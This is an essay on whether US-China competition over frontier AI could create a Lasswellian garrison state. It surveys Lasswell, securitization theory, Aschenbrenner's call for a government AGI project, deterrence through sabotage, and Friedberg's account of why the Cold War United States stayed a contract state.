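# Whether geopolitical competition over AI will produce a garrison state controlling frontier development

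## What a garrison state is

A garrison state is a society in which specialists on violence (soldiers, police and intelligence officials) are the most powerful group and a lasting danger justifies their rule. The American political scientist Harold Lasswell introduced the term in the 1930s. He feared that modern countries, including democracies, might become garrison states if they expected war for long enough. The same worry now applies to competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, because governments that see AI as a source of military power may put its development under their security services.

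Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do much of that work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and stay within the limits that people intend for it. Someone has to choose those aims and limits, decide what evidence of safety is enough, and have the power to stop a model's training or release. If security officials controlled frontier development, they would probably make these choices too.

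Americans worried about military rule at home before Lasswell coined the term "garrison state." In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson told an audience in St. Louis that a country outside the League of Nations would need a great standing army, and that a nation under military orders could not be free. *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (The National Interest, 2021), which recounts the speech, defines a garrison state as one that sacrifices liberty at home to preserve its independence from other countries.

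### Lasswell's argument

Lasswell (1902–1978) came to the subject by studying propaganda. Almond (1987) recounts in *Harold Dwight Lasswell* that Lasswell wrote his doctoral dissertation on First World War propaganda and, alongside it, counted references to military glory and foreign inferiority in Prussian schoolbooks. During the Second World War he advised several government offices, including the Army's Psychological Warfare Branch.

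Air war in China shaped Lasswell's thinking. Japan bombed Shanghai in January 1932. According to *Air War and Fascist Politics in 1930s China* (Thompson, 2020), the Chinese Nationalist government and its technical experts responded with a logic of "total war", which treated maintaining the whole society, including its city planning and architecture, as a matter of defence. Japan launched a full invasion in 1937. That year Lasswell contrasted the garrison state with the civilian state in *Sino-Japanese crisis* (1937), and he developed the argument at length in *The Garrison State* (1941), an article in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

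Lasswell's idea of the garrison state starts from the effect of aircraft on war. In earlier wars, soldiers took most of the physical risk and civilians at home stayed fairly safe. Bombing removed much of that difference, a change Lasswell called the "socialization of danger". He expected civilian casualties to exceed military ones in some periods of modern war, and in the Second World War they did. Katznelson's *At the Court of Chaos* puts that war's dead at 36 million or more, most of them civilians.

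Once everyone is in danger, the whole country becomes part of the fighting, and its rulers judge every social change by what it adds to "battle potential". They therefore have to understand factories as well as weapons. Lasswell thought these rulers would have little in common with traditional officers. They would know how to supervise production, manage staff and handle public relations, because a modern army cannot fight without these skills. Power would pass from the businessman, whom he called the specialist on bargaining, to a soldier who had learned much of what the businessman knew.

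Such rulers still need people to obey. Force alone is not enough, because a modern assembly line is easy to sabotage. Workers have to feel that they share in a common effort, and danger that falls on everyone helps to create that feeling. Lasswell expected the rulers to add propaganda, somewhat more equal incomes and a universal duty to work, with forced labour for people who refused. Plebiscites would replace elections, and independent associations would disappear. Legislatures would vanish or meet briefly each year to ratify the leaders' decisions. The rulers would still speak in the name of the people, a practice Lasswell called mystic "democracy".

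The rulers of a garrison state sustain it through fear, using war scares to persuade people to go without consumer goods. But a scare that never ends in war eventually loses its effect, and Lasswell thought the rulers would then feel a need for bloodshed. He also thought they might instead prefer ceremony to battle, because they would have comfortable positions to lose.

Lasswell expected a modern garrison state to be far less rigid than the military states of antiquity, because it would need physicists and engineers to keep finding new methods, and they could use fairly impersonal tests to show that the methods worked. The military elite would still set the framework for their work. A similar arrangement for AI would leave researchers free to improve the models while security officials chose the models' values and limits.

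Much of Lasswell's 1941 article now reads as a portrait of the dictatorships of its day, and its least secure claim is that danger leads people to obey. Lasswell asserted this without testing it, and closed by asking for better data. Fitch (1985), in *The Garrison State in America*, later looked for expectations of violence in presidential State of the Union messages since 1946 and in opinion surveys. He assumed that such expectations, together with a clear enemy, were necessary for a garrison state but not sufficient. *War, Revolution, and the Growth of the Coercive State* (1988) emphasizes success in conflict instead. It argues that states that do well out of violent conflict develop militarized and police institutions and favour coercion next time, while elites whose wars go badly turn to other methods. If that is right, who wins a rivalry may matter more than how long it lasts. Friedberg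 (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, argues that American hostility to central power held back the development of a garrison state, even though the country built a national security state (permanent military, intelligence and secrecy institutions) after 1945.

### A future to watch for

In 1941 Lasswell presented the garrison state as a "developmental construct", an explicit picture of a possible future that people can watch for and try to avoid. He did not claim it was inevitable. A construct covers the whole society, and building one takes imagination as well as a careful study of past trends. Extending a population curve into the next decade is simpler because it follows a single item. Lasswell thought a rational person would hold several constructs at once and give each a probability. The purpose was to help scientists who valued democracy know which research was urgent.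 Almond finds the same purpose throughout Lasswell's career, in the belief that political science had a duty to work out a "politics of prevention" against war and other evils.

If a country avoids becoming a garrison state, Lasswell's defenders can use this argument to say that the warning worked, so no single case refutes him. The construct is useful only if it comes with signs that an observer could look for and fail to find.

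When Lasswell restated the hypothesis in 1962, he still expected the mixed elites of the nineteenth century to give way to military and police dominance, and he doubted that the destructiveness of modern weapons would bring nations together in a voluntary peace. But he now thought that a garrison state could keep many of the outward forms of democracy while officers, and civilians who had taken on a military outlook, came to hold effective power. This revision made a garrison state harder to recognize. A closed legislature would have been good evidence for the 1941 version, but the 1962 version could keep its legislature open, so an open legislature is only weak evidence against it.

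More recent research has used a looser definition. The Graduate Institute's *Garrison State Project*, which David Sylvan led from 2015 to 2019, studied seven democracies over almost seventy years. The project used the term for developed democracies whose national security organisations grow, become more active and face less and less oversight. This definition makes the garrison state a matter of degree, which helps with comparison. However, many countries with an expanding intelligence service would then qualify to some extent.

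### How AI becomes a security matter

Before security officials can take over a field, somebody usually has to persuade others that it is a security matter. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars that formed around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver in the 1990s, calls this securitization. A politician or official presents something as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts the claim, it will also accept exceptional measures and secrecy that ordinary politics would have ruled out. The claim may well be true, but the Copenhagen scholars were interested in how people use such claims and in the audience's ability to reject them.

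Elif Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, sees something like this happening to frontier AI. She writes that many governments increasingly regard it as a strategic capability to secure, and no longer primarily as a commercial innovation to regulate. She points to defence units that experiment with frontier models, federal agencies that seek early access, and export controls on advanced chips that tie a company's growth to foreign policy. She is offering commentary rather than measurement, and she notes that the United States has neither nationalised the companies nor formally abandoned civilian oversight. She worries about "unexamined securitisation", in which strategic needs shape the technology before civilian rules have matured.

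She also observes that AI companies' safety work increasingly overlaps with security agencies' priorities, such as making models that hold up under attack. This could make a transfer of alignment decisions easy to miss, because the tests might stay the same while different people judged the results.

Securitization is still a much smaller thing than a garrison state. Governments have securitized migration and drugs without soldiers taking charge of society.

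### Four tests

An observer can check whether a state fits Lasswell's picture by asking four questions. Do security officials or civilians have the final say? How much of the knowledge is secret? Does the state command people, money and firms, or does it hire and buy what it needs? Can courts, legislatures and dissenters still reverse a decision?

Lasswell's distinction between authority, the power people formally expect someone to hold, and control, the power that person has in practice, helps identify who has the final say. A minister who signs whatever the generals send has authority without control. The best evidence therefore comes from disagreements, such as when military officials want to use a model that civilian reviewers think is unsafe. An elected leader who agrees with the generals is harder to classify. Voters can remove that leader, so the decision is formally civilian, but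 the leader may be the kind of militarized civilian Lasswell had in mind in 1962.

Secrecy matters because people cannot object to what they do not know about. In AI, one can judge it by whether researchers may publish their methods and whether outsiders can read safety test results. Companies keep secrets too, but they can choose to publish them, whereas a state can imprison people for revealing classified information. Secrecy also makes the other three questions harder to answer, because a lack of evidence for security control may only mean that officials have hidden it. The Graduate Institute project found it nearly impossible to measure the garrison state by budgets, because most governments conceal their intelligence spending, often among dozens of other budget lines.

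A state can command what it needs from its society or purchase it. Friedberg divides these needs into money, manpower, arms production, military research and the industries that support defence. Governments everywhere tax, so taxation does little to identify a garrison state. A researcher who can decline a defence contract and carry on working is selling a service, while one whom the state assigns to a secret laboratory is under command. Many cases fall in between. For example, a government that controls the supply of advanced chips can, without issuing an order, make it very hard for a company to refuse.

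Reversal depends on counterweights, meaning institutions or groups able to block, expose or undo what security officials decide. Hearings and reports are weak evidence that these exist. A judge striking down an order is much stronger evidence, as is an engineer publishing an objection without being fired or jailed. Lasswell did not count emergency powers, however sweeping, as a garrison state because they lack its permanence and acceptance. For example, Britain's Parliament postponed general elections during the Second World War, but voters removed Winston Churchill's government in the election of July 1945.

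The four answers can differ. A government could classify a great deal and still buy everything it needs from private firms. The term is also hard to apply to a single industry, because Lasswell was describing a whole society. A government could put AI laboratories under military control while newspapers and elections continued as before. Whether that would count as a garrison state depends on how much of ordinary life comes to run on AI. Davutoğlu describes the technology as infrastructure that permeates civilian life. If she is right, military control of the laboratories would affect civilians much more than military control of a missile factory.

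### What a garrison state is not

A government can have great power over an industry without resembling the garrison state Lasswell described. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. But civilians run the agency, Congress defined its powers, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

State ownership is also different from a garrison state. After Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, the state owned the pits and employed the miners. The miners could still leave, or strike as they did in 1972 and 1974, and in 1994 Parliament passed a law to sell the industry.

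Military dictatorship is easier to confuse with a garrison state, because officers have the final say. In Chile under Augusto Pinochet, from 1973 to 1990, they censored the press and killed opponents, but they did not organise the economy around war. They put free-market economists in charge of economic policy and sold many state companies. Lasswell set such regimes aside. He wrote that military dictators in countries far from the main centres of industry merely used some elements of modern technology and had not integrated their rule with it.

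Japan in the 1930s fits better, and Lasswell put it first when he considered the order in which garrison states might appear. Its military leaders took over the state slowly, after parliamentary government had failed to cope with crises at home and abroad and voters had lost faith in party politics. By the end of the decade Japan was a dictatorship in practice, though its 1889 constitution was still in force.

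## The view that rivalry will bring frontier AI under security control

Japan's officers took most of a decade to gain control of the state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects American security officials to move much faster on AI. He made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He compares the coming change to the spring of 2020, when the United States ignored Covid until the danger was close and then, within weeks, shut down and spent trillions of dollars. His argument runs as follows:

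1. Frontier AI may decide the balance of power between countries.
2. A rival can steal it or match it.
3. Private companies cannot protect it from a determined foreign state.
4. No government will therefore leave it in private hands.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the essays, Aschenbrenner illustrates the military stakes with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. A country that had it one to three years before its rivals would then have an advantage like the coalition's. If AI systems quickly took over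 improving AI, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

He expects China to keep up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its methods. In a decade, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks power, more than chips, will limit the largest training clusters. Spies could steal the methods from poorly guarded laboratories. They could also steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, which would give China the finished system without having to train its own.

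In *IV. The Project*, another of the essays, he argues that a private company probably could not withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring. They would have to work in rooms built for classified material, and they would be less free to leave. He also objects to company control itself. Nobody would let Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal, he writes, and superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon of all. Laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for a long time, whereas the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. (OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

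A company that cannot guard its own model weights needs outside protection, but it does not obviously need the agencies protecting it to decide what values the model has. Intelligence agencies could protect a laboratory while civilians kept the final say, although whoever grants the security clearances can also exclude critics from the discussions. Aschenbrenner's case for a proper chain of command also assumes that elected leaders will keep control of the military throughout a severe emergency, and Lasswell wrote about the garrison state because he doubted that they would.

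### Why danger might enlarge the state

Two older theories support the prediction. The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his in 1975: "War made the state, and the state made war." European rulers needed money for armies, so they built tax offices and bureaucracies to collect it. Rulers who failed to do this tended to lose their territory to those who had.

The economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), described a ratchet in which a government gains powers in a crisis and gives up only some of them afterwards. For instance, the top rate of American federal income tax was 7 per cent in 1915, reached 77 per cent in 1918 and was still 25 per cent in 1925. Higgs thought that living with a government's new powers also changes people's minds about what it may do.

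Aschenbrenner expects the government's hold to loosen. Once the most dangerous years have passed, he writes, companies will develop civilian uses of superintelligence on their own, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. If Higgs is right about the ratchet, officials will probably keep some of their emergency powers over that civilian business.

Neither theory shows that rivalry without war is enough to expand state power. Tilly studied countries that fought each other constantly. Higgs counted the Great Depression as a crisis, but voters felt its effects directly. Tilly also found that rulers who depended on merchants' money had to bargain for it, which gave the merchants some say in government. American AI companies are very rich, so his theory is also a reason to expect them to keep some influence.

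### Who predicts state control and who wants it

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people can. He also reluctantly supports the project because he sees no other sane option.

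He thinks it would probably resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. In his scenario, the laboratories agree more or less voluntarily to merge, Congress pays, and the Senate confirms the key officials. Civilians would formally have the final say, and the state would buy most of what it needed, but the secrecy would be severe. His deadline has not yet passed, but in December 2026 the leading American laboratories were still separate, competing companies.

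The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, first recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but does not predict that this will happen. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The measures it proposed are more modest than the program's name suggests. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill important defence orders first.

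In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported for Reuters that the commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategy. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The commission has kept AI among its top priorities. Its 2025 report urged a sweeping initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists AI, chips and data security as the main subjects of the report the commission published on 18 November 2026.

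*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) agrees that superintelligence is a matter of national security but opposes a Manhattan Project to build it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. It describes the project as a desert compound full of AI chips, which goes well beyond anything on the commission's list. Satellites could see such a compound, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens.

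Hendrycks and his co-authors object mainly that China would not wait for an American superintelligence project to succeed. A superintelligence would threaten China whether the United States controlled it or nobody did. China would therefore try to sabotage the project, first by using hackers or insiders to spoil training runs, then by attacking power and cooling systems, and as a last resort by bombing the data centres. Building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

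"Superintelligence Strategy" calls for governments to track every advanced AI chip, much as they track enriched uranium, and to help protect model weights. Under its plan, intelligence services would also watch rival projects. The security services' role in AI could therefore grow a great deal without a single state project.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He wants a binding agreement that stops the companies releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and arms control between the two governments. He neither predicts nor calls for a state takeover. He thinks China should want to negotiate now because it is behind, and he fears that it may otherwise move to control Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes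 most of the world's best chips.

Some of Ferguson's evidence counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In May President Donald Trump treated rivalry with China as a reason to leave AI companies alone. He postponed an order for voluntary government review of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

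Aschenbrenner would answer that Washington has not yet had the shock he expected, either a frightening demonstration, perhaps of an AI hacking critical systems, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. But something like that demonstration had already happened before the June order. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The order still only asked companies for voluntary review 30 days before release, which is far less than taking them over.

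The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left that the state should seize AI companies without paying their owners, and he is not much concerned with whether this is likely. He made the argument in a column for *Zeteo* at the end of October 2026, which he republished as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He regards seizure as a matter of popular sovereignty. Part of his complaint is that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, so he strongly opposes control by generals. But he would use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War, and which gives its powers to the president. That makes such control harder to avoid, and a government that seized AI companies this way would need further rules to keep security officials from running them.

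### How close China is

The pressure on Washington depends partly on how far behind China is, and the gap seems smaller in models than in computing power. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said China's open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed near the frontier. But publicly available models may understate the American lead, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations. In May Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so it evidently did not think such a lead was already secure.

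Ferguson thinks China lags in AI mainly because the United States invests much more in computing power and can get the most advanced chips. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, so it cannot make such chips cheaply in large numbers. Anthropic, which Ferguson quotes, has said that the United States could have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions on China, as Anthropic was urging. So far a shortage of good chips has held China back more than a shortage of electricity, the reverse of what Aschenbrenner expected.

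According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner also warned that without better barriers the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. In its November report, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers to a very large number of questions. Anyone who can use the product can attempt this, so guarding the weights would not prevent it. The companies would have to limit who may use their models, as Ferguson proposes.

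The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused China of chip smuggling and industrial-scale fraud in a report that ChinaTechNews (2026) summarized. Lawmakers who believe such charges do not necessarily want to restrict access to AI. The Homeland Security report says America lacks a competitive open-weight model, and its first recommendation is to build one. The government could not keep such a model secret, because anyone could download it.

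### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

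The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

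None of the reported terms limits what either country may train or lets either inspect the other's data centres. A channel may help prevent a misunderstanding, but both governments have about as much reason to race as before. The United States tightened its chip restrictions shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, though the two leaders agreed there to keep their trade truce. Lasswell's garrison state depended on a public that expected war for years on end, and three summits in one year do little to create that expectation.

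### Whether anyone can hold a decisive lead

The claim that frontier AI may decide the balance of power is the weakest part of the argument. It is true only if a lead in AI brings a large military advantage and lasts long enough for the leading country to use it.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to military dominance through AI. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome them, for example with sensors that find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones that disable missiles before launch. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that the attacker could never test such a plan under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, systems disconnected from networks and other ways of delivering a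 bomb. Fearon concludes that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about the next few years, but it is weaker if military science speeds up as much as some people at AI companies expect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, imagines AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would then enter service against detection methods that nobody had expected until fifty years after its retirement. This is a thought experiment, and the paper leaves open whether a decisive advantage is possible.

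They also interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom felt they could predict the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told them that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. A country could have the best models and still be slow to turn them into better weapons.

Keeping a lead may be harder still. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, whereas Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it by June 2026. Aschenbrenner himself says a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in such a close race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI. America's advantage in computing power could lengthen its lead if AI systems take over more of the research,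 but nobody knows by how much.

If leads are short, a government gains less from guarding the laboratories than Aschenbrenner supposes, but officials might guard them anyway. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Some American leaders already believe the stakes are total. Ferguson quotes Bessent as saying that if the United States does not win in AI, "then it's game over". The administration Bessent was serving in at the time nevertheless settled for voluntary review.

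## The view that the United States will again rely on private firms

The Trump administration's decision to ask AI companies to cooperate has a Cold War precedent. American leaders also believed then that they were in a struggle for survival, yet the United States bought most of its weapons from private companies and never put its whole economy on a permanent war footing. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg tried to explain this in a 1992 article, "Why Didn't the United States Become a Garrison State?", and in a 2000 book. According to Petersen's (2003) summary of the article in *General Issues I*, a set of MIT lecture notes, the United States became a "contract state". If Friedberg's explanation still holds, competition with China may leave frontier AI in private hands too.

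Friedberg accepts Tilly's claim that war builds states. He thinks the United States began this process late because oceans had protected it for a century and a half and because its founders were partly reacting against Europe's powerful states. After 1945, the pressure to build a stronger state met several kinds of resistance. The Constitution divides power between the president and Congress, so opponents of an ambitious plan had more than one chance to stop it. Organised groups fought measures that would hurt their interests. Many Americans believed that a strong central government endangered their freedom.

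He gives most weight to institutions and beliefs. He thinks hostility to state power restrained even officials who stood to gain from a bigger government, though it was also a useful argument for people who had selfish reasons to oppose a measure. Some of the most senior American officials tried hardest to keep the state small, whereas national leaders in other countries have often been the most eager to expand it.

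Friedberg concentrates on the years from 1945 to about 1961. For each thing the state needed, from money to military research, he asks which stronger measures the government could realistically have adopted and why it didn't. He compares the government with what influential people at the time thought the country needed to survive. This approach is sensible because comparing the American government of 1930 with that of 1950 would show only that it grew.

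### Taxes and conscription

Congress cut income taxes in 1948, over President Harry Truman's veto, even as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Truman held the military budget to about $15 billion a year until the Korean War began in 1950. The historian Victor Davis Hanson, in *Fortress America*, his Washington Examiner review of Friedberg's book, points out that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all cut back the armed forces' requests for new weapons, often against fierce opposition in Congress. That supports Friedberg's point about leaders restraining themselves, but it gives less support to his point about divided government, because Congress often wanted to spend more. Taxes also remained high, and the top rate of federal income tax was still 91 per cent in 1963.

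Universal military training is a clearer case. After the Second World War, Truman and the army pressed for every fit young man to train, in peacetime as well as in war. The strongest opposition came from educators and clergymen, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Military Menace*. Under the version that reached Congress in 1952, men would have trained for six months soon after turning 18 and then spent seven and a half years in the reserves. The programme would eventually have taken about 300,000 trainees a year, The Harvard Crimson reported.

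Congress had approved universal military training in principle in 1951, but it still had to vote to start the programme. The Harvard Crimson's *House Sends UMT Measure Back to Committee Stage* describes how the bill failed in March 1952. The House first replaced it with compulsory military training in schools, then changed its mind the same afternoon and shelved the bill by 236 votes to 162. The United States was fighting in Korea at the time, so the members who voted against the bill almost certainly believed the danger was real.

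The country did keep its ordinary draft, which took only some young men. Hanson reports that it took 6 per cent of eligible men in 1953 and less than 0.5 per cent by 1960. Resistance had kept the burden light for a decade, but the draft law was still in force, and the government used it to call up more than 1.8 million men during the Vietnam War.

### Factories and arsenals

In 1947 Congress created the National Security Resources Board to plan how industry would mobilize for a war. The board could advise the president but not give orders to companies, and Eisenhower abolished it in 1953. He also lifted the wage and price controls that Truman had imposed during the Korean War. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Friedberg thinks weaker resistance might have led to central planning, higher tariffs, subsidies for chosen industries, and public production of weapons.

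The government tried hardest to change where companies built their factories. A few atomic bombs could have destroyed much of American industry, because so many plants were clustered in cities such as Detroit and Pittsburgh. In 1951 Albert Rains, a congressman from Alabama, proposed forcing new defence plants into less populated areas inland. Members of Congress from New England, the Middle Atlantic states and the Great Lakes, which already had the factories, together defeated the proposal.

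Truman then tried to achieve part of the same result by executive order. Time's *Spread Out* reported that he wanted new defence plants 10 to 20 miles from established industrial centres. In the *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (Truman, 1951), he told officials to apply dispersal standards when giving companies emergency loans, scarce building materials and tax-relief certificates. In a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project, supporters of the programme replied to critics that it did not tell any company where to locate. This was true in a narrow sense, but a company that ignored the policy could lose government contracts and materials.

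According to Petersen, the policy had faded by the late 1950s despite these powers. Ptak (2015) quotes an admission in a document that "there is no active program of dispersion", although a defence mobilization order had made the federal government responsible for dispersing new essential facilities.

Weapons production moved from public to private hands. During the Second World War the government had paid for many factories. John Snyder, who helped run the federal Defense Plant Corporation, recalled that it advanced more than $11 billion for plants making aircraft, synthetic rubber, magnesium and aluminium, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Private contractors ran many of the government-owned plants, an arrangement whose growth Mark Wilson traces in *Destructive Creation*. The government sold many of the plants after the war.

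Before the war, the armed forces designed and made many of their own weapons in army arsenals and navy yards. In the Cold War they increasingly chose private designs. For example, the privately designed M-16 rifle replaced the M-14, which came from a government arsenal. Navy yards gradually stopped building ships for the fleet, and the armed forces paid universities and companies to do much of their research.

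Nuclear weapons were the major exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on making them. Friedberg's argument is about military production as a whole, so one exception does not refute it. But people who expect a government takeover of AI are usually thinking of the atomic bomb, and rifles and fighter aircraft are a poor guide to how a government treats a technology it considers uniquely dangerous.

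### What the Cold War cost each side

American defence spending was about 37 per cent of GDP in 1944 and about 3.5 per cent in 1948. It reached about 14 per cent in 1953, the last year of the Korean War, then fell to around 9 per cent by 1960 and was about the same in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. By 1979 it was below 5 per cent, and Ronald Reagan's military build-up raised it only to about 6 per cent in 1986. Hanson calls spending in the 1950s and 1960s "remarkably modest", at less than 10 per cent apart from occasional spikes, but the Korean spike was large and lasted several years.

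Soviet figures are much less certain, because the government published a false defence budget and set most prices itself. The official budget for 1989 was about 20 billion roubles, but that year Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the real figure was 77 billion. For years the CIA had estimated that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet output. In 1976 it raised this to 11 to 13 per cent, mainly because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15 to 17 per cent, and some outside economists thought the true share was 25 per cent or more.

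By all of the later estimates, the Soviet military burden was at least twice the American one. Some of the difference came from economic size rather than state strength, because the Soviet Union had to spend a larger share of its much smaller economy to build comparable forces. Still, it kept up that spending for decades while its people went without many consumer goods, much as Lasswell had expected the rulers of a garrison state to do.

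Friedberg believes American restraint helped the United States win, because it protected economic growth and kept voters willing to support a long competition. The Claremont Review of Books raises the opposite possibility, that more pressure on Moscow in the 1940s and 1950s might have ended the Cold War much earlier. Neither claim can be tested directly. For AI, the more useful question is whether hostility to state power caused the restraint.

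### Nuclear weapons, oceans and profits

The political scientist Stephen Krasner offered a simpler explanation in 1978, that nuclear weapons let the United States build the most formidable military force in the world "even with a weak government". A country that can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities does not need to train every young man or plan for years of wartime production. Petersen's notes connect this to Eisenhower, who needed less manpower and industrial policy once he relied on nuclear retaliation and expected any war to be short.

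Friedberg answers that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but responded to them very differently, by preparing for a long, all-out war. Some influential Americans wanted to do the same, and Eisenhower could have, but he wanted to balance the budget. This is a good reply to the claim that the technology settled the matter, but it does not show that American resistance to a stronger state would have held if the country had had no cheaper way to defend itself. When the United States fought a large conventional war in Korea, defence spending almost tripled as a share of the economy in three years.

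The effects of geography are harder to separate from those of politics. The Soviet Union had long land borders and had lost about 27 million people after Germany invaded in 1941. The United States had oceans on either side and weak neighbours. Friedberg thinks this protection ended with the Second World War, and reviewers such as Domin accept his account. But Soviet bombers and missiles were a different kind of danger from an army at the border. Petersen's notes raise the question of whether the United States would have been the same with the Soviet Union in Canada's place. Comparing the two superpowers cannot settle this, because they differed in both geography and political beliefs.

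Other critics doubt that the distinction between public and private is the important one. Hanson expects them to ask how "private" a company is when it depends on subsidized research contracts, gets federal help to sell weapons abroad and employs former officers as salesmen. Business interests can also explain some of the victories that Friedberg credits partly to ideas. The northern congressmen who stopped Rains were defending their factories, and they had reason to do so even without the argument against central planning in Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*.

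Friedberg admits that self-interest played a part, and that some principled opponents of federal power were isolationists or racists defending segregation. But self-interest did not always favor a smaller government. Contractors had good reason both to oppose government arsenals and to want more military spending. They helped to keep weapons production private while making the military establishment larger.

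The historian Michael Hogan takes a darker view of the same years in *A Cross of Iron*. He accepts that the outcome could have been much worse, but stresses that military influence spread into civilian life, the presidency grew more powerful, and housing and education lost money to defence. His account is more compatible with Friedberg's than it looks, because Friedberg deliberately set aside the Cold War's effects on American law, politics and education to study how the state obtained money, people and weapons. Friedberg's evidence is therefore strong on whether the government commanded or bought what it needed, but weak on secrecy, since a government could buy all its weapons on the open market and still hide from its citizens what they did.

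### People who apply the argument to AI

Adam Thierer makes the most direct case against government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He rejects both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. Under either, he expects that officials would choose which firms and methods to support, new competitors would find it harder to enter, and companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. He also expects the United States to lose the private dynamism that gives it an advantage over China, and warns that governments could push for AI models that favour some opinions and suppress others.

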